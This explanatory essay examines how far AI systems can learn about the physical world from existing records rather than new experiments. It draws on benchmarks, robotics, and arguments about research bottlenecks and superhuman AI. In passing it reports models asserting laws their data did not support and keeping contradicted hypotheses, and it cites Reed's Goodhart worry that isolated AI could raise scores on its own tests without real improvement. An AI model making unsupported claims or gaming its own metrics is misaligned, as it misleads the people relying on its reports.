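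The network learned to do this mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 shapes determined by experiment. Repeating those experiments would cost about $17 billion, at a commonly cited average of $100,000 each. AlphaFold also needs the order of the amino acids, which somebody has to read from the organism's genes. It performs much worse on proteins with few known relatives.

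AlphaFold shows that something can be predictable even when the number of possibilities is huge. Protein shapes follow patterns, and a model with enough examples could learn them. But AlphaFold is poor evidence that knowing the laws is enough, because its examples came from fifty years of measurement. It does show how much can be predicted from a given amount of observation. Its predictions outnumber the measured shapes in the archive by more than a thousand to one, though they vary in quality and many are for closely related proteins.

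Even AlphaFold's confident predictions are less reliable than good measurements. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray data. The typical prediction differed from the experimental structure by about 1 ångström, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals differed by about 0.6 ångströms. They recommended treating predictions as hypotheses.

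The third version, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. It has trouble with proteins that change shape. That same year, Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested several versions of AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two distinct folds. For seven such proteins outside the training data, AlphaFold predicted the second fold only once in hundreds of thousands of attempts.

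Another test, published by Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill in 2025, suggests why. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and altered the amino acids in its binding pocket on the computer. In one version they removed the parts that hold the ATP in place, and in another they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids. ATP should no longer have bound there, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still tended to put it in the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. The programs had apparently learned more about where ATP usually goes in such proteins than about the forces that keep it there.

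## What have AI systems learned about the world without acting in it?

AlphaFold learned mainly from one kind of measurement. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, learns from almost anything people have written down. Meta's Llama 3, for example, learned from about 15 trillion such pieces, called tokens. Many newer systems also learn from images and video. Much of this material records observations that people, rather than the AI systems, chose and made. Text contains only what somebody noticed and thought worth writing. Photographs also contain details that nobody noticed, which makes them more like instrument readings than testimony.

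These systems do act in a limited sense, because developers also train them by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where a model runs its code and gets the result. But they learn mostly about computers this way, and their knowledge of stones and planets comes almost entirely from the records.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that training on text alone is not enough, because "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they mean the marks or sounds of a language, and by meaning they mean the relation between form and something outside language that people use it to talk about.

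Bender and Koller imagine two people who live alone on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then she describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. Later, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because it has no idea what coconuts, sticks and bears are. They also tried the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and got useless replies.

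The story includes a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning, and the prediction has not held up for models that learn from a great deal of text. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and they can suggest improvements to a device that a user has just made up. A defender can fairly reply that the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, and that these had never mentioned bears. But that would mean the octopus failed because it had too little text, rather than because it learned from text alone.

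The claim about meaning is harder to test, because a critic can always say that a model gives good advice without understanding any of it. For knowledge of nature, it matters more that text depends on the world. People write that Lyon is south of Paris because it is. The messages on the cable carry information about the islands, much as a seismogram carries information about the Earth's core. The octopus has therefore observed the islands in the broad sense of the word, though very indirectly.

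Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found evidence in 2023 that Llama 2, a text-only model, had learned a rough map of the world from reading. They fitted a simple formula to convert the numbers with which the model represents some place names into latitude and longitude. The formula also located other places fairly accurately.

Text conveys some features of human concepts better than others. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and several language models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings matched people's well on qualities such as pleasantness, less well on which senses people use to perceive a thing, and least well on which parts of the body they use with it. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings of visual features. The models are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better. The ratings also cover only how people experience things, which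 is a small part of what there is to know about them. A model could misjudge how much people use their legs with a ladder and still correctly estimate how much weight the ladder will hold.

### Orbits without forces

A model trained on physics books can state Newton's law of gravitation because the books contain it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model trained only to predict orbits can find such a law itself. The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position.

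The model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that just repeats the planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further, to predict the force on each planet. Force follows simply from the masses and the distance, so a model that had already found Newton's mechanics should have learned this from a modest number of examples. Its predictions were poor. The researchers ran a program that searches for the formula that best describes a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, one of which was

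$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

where m₁ is one of the two masses. This force does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Missing information in the data may explain part of the failure, but not all of it. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, and every planet was far lighter than its star. A planet's mass therefore had no effect on its orbit and could hardly be inferred from it, although the force is proportional to that mass. But Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the extra training. They also got a nonsensical law from a model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, even though both masses can be inferred from the motions of such pairs.

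Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that what a model learns depends heavily on its design. Vafa's model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, which it managed only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their model ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions it could use. With only the last two positions, a model can extend the planet's path in a straight line, but it has to work out the acceleration to predict how far the path will bend. They could read the force almost exactly from this model's internal activity. When the model could use 100 positions, they could read the shape of the ellipse almost exactly but the force only roughly. In effect, it had learned Kepler's description of the orbits instead of Newton's, and it made better long-range predictions than the model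 with two positions.

So the orbit study shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model has learned about forces. It does not show that transformers, let alone all predictive models, are unable to learn about them. If a model can predict the orbit well enough by continuing an ellipse, it can succeed in training without finding the force. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws require only two, so they supplied some of the physics themselves. They also showed that the force is present in the model's activity, but not that the model would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

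Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three leading language models of early 2025. They gave the models a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. The predictions were mostly poor, although textbooks in the models' training data state Newton's law of gravitation many times.

### Finding laws by experiment

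*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that, unlike the orbit models, could choose what to observe. A model sets the inputs of a simulated experiment, such as two masses and the distance between them, receives the result, and repeats this until it proposes a law. The laws governing the experiments are altered versions of real ones; for example, an exponent may change from two to three. A model that only recalls the textbook formula will be wrong.

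The test has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In the easiest tasks, the model measures the hidden law directly. In the hardest, the law is more heavily altered and forms one part of a larger system, so the model has to isolate the law's effect using other equations it is given. An answer counts as correct if it has the right form, even if its constants are wrong.

GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, found the right law in 75.9 per cent of tasks, but in only 40.3 per cent of the hardest group. Extended reasoning made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 scored 8.9 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model but was trained to reason at length, scored 43.4 per cent. Both could run the same experiments, so R1's advantage came from choosing better experiments or inferring more from the results.

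Even small random errors in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. Letting models run their own code helped the weaker models but held back some stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues think the stronger models started fitting constants to a formula before they had looked for a better one.

The newest scores come from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They had models keep a record of each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. This raised the score of Muse-Glimmer-30B, a fairly small model, from 66.5 to 72.1 per cent. Yu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, so a score below GPT-5's does not show that progress has stopped.

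Their analysis of mistakes covered 243 attempts by another small model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In 25 per cent of them, the model made claims that its own data did not support. In 16 per cent, it acknowledged that a result conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. With the record, these figures fell to 20 and 10 per cent. These failures come from how the model used its observations, so more observations alone might not have prevented them.

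Yu and colleagues also used DiscoverPhysics, in which models observe particles moving in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. The measurements are noisy, and a model must explain the law as well as predict the motion. The best success rate on the first attempt was 15 per cent. With three attempts per world, the best system succeeded at least once in 36 per cent of worlds.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that in NewtonBench the relevant variables are already identified for the model. The benchmark therefore leaves out a difficult part of research, which is working out which variables matter. Galileo, for example, had to find out whether weight, material or the surrounding air affects how fast a body falls.

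### Models that stop in the past

Researchers can keep a model from recalling the answer by altering the laws, or by training it only on text written before anyone knew the answer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested asking a model trained on such text to arrive at general relativity.

Several suitable models now exist. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Those years include publications after general relativity, so Talkie can't be used to test whether a model could arrive at that theory, but someone could ask it to predict the antielectron, which Dirac proposed in 1931.

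Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 does not work reliably. Even when a model is trained from scratch on old books, a modern AI system that transcribes the scanned pages may insert facts from its own training. Talkie's developers therefore used older text-recognition software, which makes more spelling mistakes but has no later facts to insert.

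Another group tested TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), reports that descriptions of events from around the cutoff onwards are harder for such models to predict, as expected if the later events are new to them. But the check can miss leaks. A model may have learned about an event of 1850 from a book written in 1950, and a test about wars and elections may not reveal a stray post-1913 paragraph about physics.

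None of these models appears to have made a later discovery under conditions that outsiders have checked. This is weak evidence that a model could not, because Talkie's training text is less than 2 per cent as long as Llama 3's, and models of its size do not make major discoveries in physics even when trained on modern physics.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because the question can leak information. If physics in 1911 contained 1,000 equally promising puzzles, telling a model to think about why gold and copper fall at the same rate would supply about 10 bits of information that Einstein had to find for himself.

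### Learning an unfamiliar game

In March 2026 ARC Prize, an American foundation that builds tests of AI, released ARC-AGI-3. It consists of simple-looking games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the goal and then reach it. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. At the launch, ARC Prize calculated it for each level as

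$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1, where h is a human benchmark for the number of actions and a is the system's own number. A system that needed ten times as many actions as the benchmark got 1 per cent.

In ARC Prize's results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch, about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, and 99.9 per cent on the same day in a different set-up.

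ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, a model keeps only the notes it chose to write down between moves. The other set-up uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories so that they still fit.

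Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With OpenAI's memory features and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, well above its best result in the standard set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8 per cent came from the standard set-up, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in that set-up, not the 99.9 per cent that many news reports used.

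The higher score seems more relevant to how well a system can learn by acting, though, because the people who played the games could also remember what they had tried. With its memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. AI systems no longer need far more trials than people to learn an unfamiliar environment of this kind.

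Nature is a much harder environment than these games, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can often settle a question with one trial. Cavendish had to allow for air currents, heat and magnetism before he could trust a reading. Each game also has a definite goal, and ARC Prize confirmed in advance that people can solve it. The rules use only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and simple geometry, whereas physicists had to invent concepts like the curvature of spacetime. The player also sees the grid itself, so the bridge rules from the world to the data are trivial. ARC Prize agrees that the games lack the complexity of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

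*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) reports a very different result from a less orderly test, in which models explore simulated rooms with objects such as movable balls and a grey tile. One room has ordinary physics, and each of the others changes a single law. Astra discovered the altered law 16.7 per cent of the time, and eleven other models never did. Claude Opus 5 sometimes named a law without evidence for it. The two tests differ in several ways, so the gap has no single explanation, but finding out that something is odd seems to be harder for these models than solving a puzzle they know is there.

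### From simulated to real robots

A robot that has practised only in a simulation faces a different problem, because the real world will not match the simulation exactly. In 2018 OpenAI trained a neural network to turn a block around in a five-fingered robotic hand. The network practised for the equivalent of about 100 years, all of it simulated. The researchers kept changing the simulated physics, including the friction, the size and mass of the block, and the strength of the motors. They were looking for a control strategy π that does well on average over many versions of the physics:

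$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[R(\pi, \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the friction, masses and so on, p is the range of values the researchers drew them from, and R measures success.

On the real hand, the network averaged about 19 successful turns in a row, compared with about one for a network that had practised with fixed physics. Any single friction value is bound to be slightly wrong, and a network that always practises with it may come to depend on it. A wide range of values is more likely to include the true one.

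The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to how the real block moved during the first few turns. Without the memory, it averaged only about five turns. Simulation had prepared the network for many possible blocks, but it still needed contact with the real one to identify which it was holding.

Varying the physics works only if researchers vary the right things over the right range, which often takes real measurements. OpenAI first adjusted its simulated hand to match recordings of the real one. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues in Zurich wanted to train a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulation, but its motors were too complicated to model accurately from the laws of mechanics and electricity. They recorded the real motors for less than four minutes, trained a small network to imitate them, and used it in the simulation. The resulting control strategy worked on the real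 robot without further practice, and ANYmal ran faster than it ever had.

In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, also in Zurich, reported that their racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift had practised in simulation, but the researchers had used a few real flights to correct how the simulation modelled air forces and camera errors. Swift knew the track in advance and relied on the surroundings looking much as they had when the researchers collected their data. A change in the lighting could make it fail, while the human pilots could adapt.

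## What would an advanced reasoner need in order to learn about its environment?

Swift got by with a few real flights because it had done most of its practice on a computer. A reasoner that wants to learn about its surroundings has six resources to draw on, and more of one can often make up for a shortage of another:

- a prior, including any theories it already accepts
- past data, whoever collected them
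- sensors
- means of intervention, such as hands, robots or a laboratory
- computing power
- time

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a new paint will last ten years outdoors. It could leave painted panels outside for ten years, but a chemist can avoid most of the waiting. She can look up how similar paints have aged, or calculate how sunlight breaks up the paint's molecules. With a good spectrometer, she may detect chemical changes within weeks, long before any cracks are visible. She can also heat the panels. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions go twice as fast for every extra 10 °C, so at 40 °C above the usual temperature, ten years of ageing would take about seven and a half months.

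Each shortcut relies on an assumption that the slow test does not. Heating the panels works only if the heat speeds up the reactions that would have happened anyway and does not start new ones. The chemist may know this from earlier paints, but then somebody has already run the slow test on those paints. She has less reason to trust the shortcut with a new kind of paint.

| If a reasoner lacks | it can often use | but this fails when |
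|---|---|---|
| a good prior | more data | the prior does not connect observed cases with unobserved ones |
| new observations | past data and computing power | the remaining hypotheses all predict the same past data |
| accurate sensors | many repeated readings | the same error affects every reading |
| means of intervention | sensors, if nature varies the right thing by itself | a hidden cause could explain the pattern equally well |
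| computing power | a physical test, such as a wind tunnel in place of an airflow calculation | nobody can build the thing or test it safely |
| time | parallel trials, harsher conditions or finer sensors | the process has a fixed pace and gives no early signs of its result |

Disagreements about what a very advanced AI could learn are mostly about how often it could do without new observations and how long it would have to wait for the ones it needed.

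### The shopping trip

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, they answer the objection that such an AI would have to wait for experimental results (*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*).

They begin by granting part of it. Suppose that a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The whole trip takes 72 minutes, so it is 2.5 times as fast as before. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the original time goes on something that becomes s times as fast, then

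$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a civilisation of brilliant minds that think 10,000 times as fast as ours. If human researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, these minds would do research only about twice as fast as people. If waiting takes 1 per cent of the time, they would be about 99 times as fast.

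But the formula assumes that the fast thinkers run the same experiments as everyone else. If extra thought lets them avoid a share r of the waiting, the speed-up becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-r)(1-p) + p/s}$$

In the half-and-half case, avoiding 90 per cent of the waiting raises the speed-up from about 2 to about 20, so the dispute is largely about how big r could be.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an advanced reasoner could greatly reduce the time it spends on experiments. It might realise that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a faster test that is just as reliable. It might run many cheap tests in parallel, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It might make a tool that speeds up the experiments, such as a single bacterium that produces all the candidate drugs. It might also skip the test by designing a device that works whichever of its ten best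 guesses is right.

Scientists already do most of these things, and they can save a lot of time. For instance, about 33 quick tests that are each right 60 per cent of the time supply, on average, as much evidence as one slow test that is right 95 per cent of the time. A laboratory that can run all 33 at once may get that evidence much sooner. This works only if the quick tests' errors are independent, which researchers usually check by comparing the quick test with the slow one.

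The Human Genome Project, one of their examples, finished two years early and $300 million under budget, having mapped most of the genome in its last two years. But it sped up because better methods and machines let biologists read DNA faster, not because they replaced observation with reasoning. About 8 per cent of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches, remained unread until 2022 because the older machines read DNA in pieces too short to show how the repeats fit together.

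Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers can't experiment much with space probes, so they take great care to get them right before launch. This is true, but much of that care consists of testing. Engineers shake a probe on a vibrating table and heat and chill it in a vacuum chamber.

Their example of a device that works under several hypotheses is the GPS satellites, which they say had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In the best-documented case, from 1977, the engineers of NTS-2, a forerunner of the GPS satellites, instead gave its clock a relativistic correction that they could switch on after launch. The clock ran without the correction for about 20 days and gained 38.2 microseconds a day, close to the 38.6 that general relativity predicted, so they switched it on. The design let them launch before they were sure the correction was needed, but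 they still measured the clock to find out. A reasoner can hedge like this when there are few possibilities and the true one is among them, but even 30 unknown yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations.

Their main example is general relativity. They write that it took eight years for anyone to test the theory on new data, and that the wait did not hold up real progress because Mercury's orbit had already shown the theory to be correct. But in 1911, eight years before the eclipse test of 1919, Einstein had only a prediction that gave half the right bending of light and did not explain Mercury's orbit. He finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait was three and a half years.

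The dates matter because the two parts of the example involve different theories. If an expedition had photographed the eclipse of 1914 successfully, Einstein could have learned that his figure was much too small, so the lack of data may have held him back at first. From late 1915 onwards, Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly right. A careful physicist could have become fairly confident without the eclipse, because astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit for other reasons. Old data could replace new data in this case, but only because it was the right kind of data.

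They add that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory sooner, with clocks on satellites or by observing the effects of black holes. Some of these tests would be quick, but others would depend on when natural events happen. For example, one star passes close to the black hole at the centre of our galaxy once every 16 years, and astronomers had to wait for its 2018 pass to measure the effect of the black hole's gravity on its light.

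### Data that do not exist yet

titotal drew a more pessimistic lesson from the falling apple, which was that observations have to be fit for purpose. Cavendish learned more about the strength of gravity from his lead balls than he could have from any number of falling apples. On this view, a reasoner can avoid new experiments only if somebody happens to have recorded the right things already.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects AI systems to take over AI research but doubts that they could then become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre. He thinks that nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and that the data a system would need for practice do not exist for most tasks. For example, people have written a great deal about negotiating but have left hardly any step-by-step records of negotiations. Improvements in sample efficiency, meaning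 how much a learner gains from each observation, would not help, however large, if there are no relevant data. Programming is an exception, since the written code is the task itself.

Reed thinks simulation would not solve the problem either, because the AI researchers could not tell whether their simulation was accurate. He points out that on a popular programming test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated AI might keep raising its scores on its own tests without improving at anything else.

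Reed's argument is most convincing for markets. Customers have not yet formed opinions of a product they have never seen, so no archive could contain those opinions. Most facts about nature, by contrast, are already determined. The melting point of an alloy that nobody has made follows from the laws of physics, and a reasoner with enough computing power might calculate it. But many particular facts about both nature and markets were never recorded. Nobody can work out from old records which minerals lie under an unsurveyed patch of seabed.

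Reed also doubts that developers could build a system that learns very quickly on the job, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on. Four months after his essay, GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 quickly enough to provide some evidence against this, although it still had to play them.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a broader list of limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some data are missing, some systems are chaotic or too complicated to predict, laws and customs restrict what anyone may do, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He gives the example of particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

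Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years despite bottlenecks, because he thinks clever reasoners gradually find ways around most of them. By the bottleneck formula, research can speed up tenfold only if at least nine-tenths of the time it takes today can be accelerated. His forecast therefore depends on better methods shrinking the share of research time that faster thinking can't reduce. This is plausible in some cases. A clinical trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, so researchers can test more effective drugs in smaller trials. But a trial to find out whether patients are still healthy after five years must last five years.

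David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has nearly used up the best human data and will have to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. Otherwise, they say, it will inherit people's mistakes. A system that had learned to reason by imitating people 300 years ago might think about physics in Newton's terms, and it would need to make predictions, run experiments and see the results to get beyond Newton.

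One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and produced another 100 million by trial and error. It is a good example of learning from experience, but it involved no observation of nature. Its feedback came from a proof checker, another computer program, which tested whether each step was valid. Mathematicians also try things out to get a feeling for what might be true, but they can do it with pencil and paper or a computer. In the bottleneck formula, p is then 1, and the speed-up is s. So rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will progress equally fast in biology.

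### Is hands-on experience special?

Thane Ruthenis objects to the emphasis on practice in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. He argues that a good rule of thumb depends only on how the environment works and what the agent is trying to achieve, so an agent that knows both can derive the rule without any examples. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good first move without playing a game. In his view, practice is useful only because it reveals how the environment works, and there may be other ways to find that out. For example, engineers could learn much of what they need to know to build a rocket from small experiments that do not involve rockets.

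Ruthenis is right that practice has no special power of its own. But he assumes that the agent knows its environment, and when that environment is nature, learning how it works is usually the hard part. Even an agent that knows the rules may need too much computation to derive good moves from them, which is why AlphaZero had to practise against itself.

In the discussion under the essay, a critic argues that nobody, however intelligent, could play expertly on an unfamiliar pinball table at the first attempt, because a photograph does not show how worn each bumper is. An AI could learn the table in far fewer games than a person, or scan it with suitable sensors instead of playing, but it would need some contact with that particular table. Ruthenis accepts that the information has to come from somewhere, and says that sensors would be enough.

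Sensors also help during the game. Suppose each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. An error the width of an atom then grows to more than two centimetres in 12 bounces, so nobody can plan a whole game in advance. Instead, a player watches the ball and corrects its path with the flippers, so they need to predict only a bounce or two ahead. Engineers steer rockets and aeroplanes in much the same way.

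Ruthenis thinks designing tiny machines out of molecules would be easier than learning a pinball table. The machines depend on the laws of physics, and everything we observe carries some information about those laws. He cites AlphaFold as a program that got more out of existing data than people could. But AlphaFold learned from an archive of measured protein shapes, and no comparable archive exists for molecular machines. Without one, a designer would have to calculate how the parts behave, and such calculations are often too slow or too inaccurate. The critic suggests building a library of tiny structures, measuring them and using the results to predict the properties of many more. It seems sensible to guess that an advanced reasoner would proceed this way, still needing some experiments but far fewer than people do.

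The research institute Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), suggests that researchers make the dispute more concrete by choosing a specific technology, stating their assumptions about the number, speed and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long those workers would take to develop it. Epoch knows of only one public analysis of quite this kind, by Damon Binder, who found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double a simple solar power system in weeks.

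Epoch's historical model is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that a rocket could leave the Earth. His equation is

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v_e the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at the start and m₁ its mass when the fuel is gone. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Hydrogen and oxygen produce exhaust at up to about 4.4 kilometres per second, so ignoring air resistance and other losses, a rocket needs 13 tonnes at launch for every tonne that escapes. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, it would need more than 70,000.

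Tsiolkovsky reached this conclusion 41 years before a rocket first entered space, using only laws and measurements that other people had published. He had shown that space travel was possible, but a working design required much more. In the early 1960s, the engineers of the F-1 engine, which later lifted astronauts towards the Moon, found that its burning fuel could start to oscillate and destroy it. They could not calculate how to prevent this, so they ran about 2,000 full-scale tests. In some of them, they set off small bombs inside the running engine to see whether the oscillations died away.

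Epoch admits that it chose successful forecasts and that a list of failed ones might look far less encouraging. The proposal is still good. The share of time spent on experiments and the share of experiments that thought could replace surely differ between rockets, drugs and solar panels, so no single figure for either would settle the argument.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

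AI systems have begun to run experiments as well as suggest them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle of a "self-driving laboratory". Software represents current knowledge, selects the next experiment and translates it into instructions that robots carry out. The results inform the next choice.

Two earlier systems suggest that an advanced reasoner would need a reliable way to interpret its measurements as well as the ability to run experiments. A-Lab, in California, ran for 17 days in 2023 and reported making 41 of 58 compounds that theory had predicted. Other chemists argued the next year that it had made no new materials. They said the software had misread the X-ray patterns, and that many of the samples were known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than the software assumed. On this account, A-Lab ran plenty of experiments but had a faulty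 way of working out the state of a sample from its sensor readings. SAMPLE, published in 2024, designed and tested versions of an enzyme. It found some that withstood temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the starting versions, after testing less than 2 per cent of the possible combinations. A clear measurement and a good method of choosing experiments replaced most of the testing.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing one standard test protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous best. GPT-5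 needed the experiments to reach this useful result, and running about 6,000 of them per round in parallel mainly saved time.

Some experiments in this field are calculations. In one session, *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent intended for self-driving laboratories, tried to evaluate 44 molecules with chemistry software and succeeded with 39 in a little over six hours. The language models cost about $13. Nobody made any of the molecules. A search like this can show which molecules are worth testing physically, as long as errors in the software do not change the ranking.

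An AI can also reduce the number of experiments by choosing more informative ones. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies, reports that GPT-5 Pro proposed a way to separate two explanations for how 2-DG, a molecule similar to glucose, affected immune cells. 2-DG can starve cells of energy, but it can also interfere with the sugars that cells attach to their proteins. Adding another sugar, mannose, repairs the second problem but not the first, so if mannose reverses the effect of 2-DG, lack of energy is probably not the cause. The researchers say that such suggestions held up in the laboratory and could have saved many months. The time saved is their own estimate, and nobody ran the same project without the AI for comparison.

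### The enzyme that Claude found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, about 950 agents running Anthropic's model Claude collected more than 200,000 possible genes for these enzymes, identified about 3,500 candidate systems and chose about 20 for a closer look.

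*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a genetic system, named ART, in some large viruses that infect bacteria. In ART, a gene for a reverse transcriptase lies beside another gene and a series of repeated DNA segments, each about 200 letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Claude found the repeats while reading the DNA directly. Ordinary search software would have missed them because it looks for features that its programmers specified in advance.

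At this point nobody at Anthropic had made a new observation of the virus, and the team's next step did not need one either. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) explains that other researchers, who were not studying ART, had published measurements in 2022 of the RNA that one such virus produces during an infection. Anthropic's scientists searched those data and found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. This is good support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that old data contain answers nobody has noticed.

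Then the scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, which also produced the small RNAs. People did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme works or uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the system might become a new way to edit genes, but called the finding preliminary.

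The discovery may also not have been Claude's own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a claim by Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, that the finding matched his team's work and that they had been sharing their research with Claude. He told CNN that they had been studying the system for years, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. Anthropic says that it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV finds no established evidence that the company used his unpublished work. Yoon and colleagues cite records of the search that show Claude finding the repeats in the DNA itself. This is evidence that Claude did not simply recall the answer, but the records cannot show what first made it likely to notice such a pattern. Outsiders could learn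 more by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything.

If Claude did learn about the repeats from Mestre, the case is an example of testimony and is much weaker evidence of what an AI can find in old data. Either way, knowing about the repeats doesn't show what ART does. To find that out, biologists will probably have to disable parts of ART in a living virus and see what changes, whereas a proof checker can settle whether a disputed proof is valid on a computer alone.
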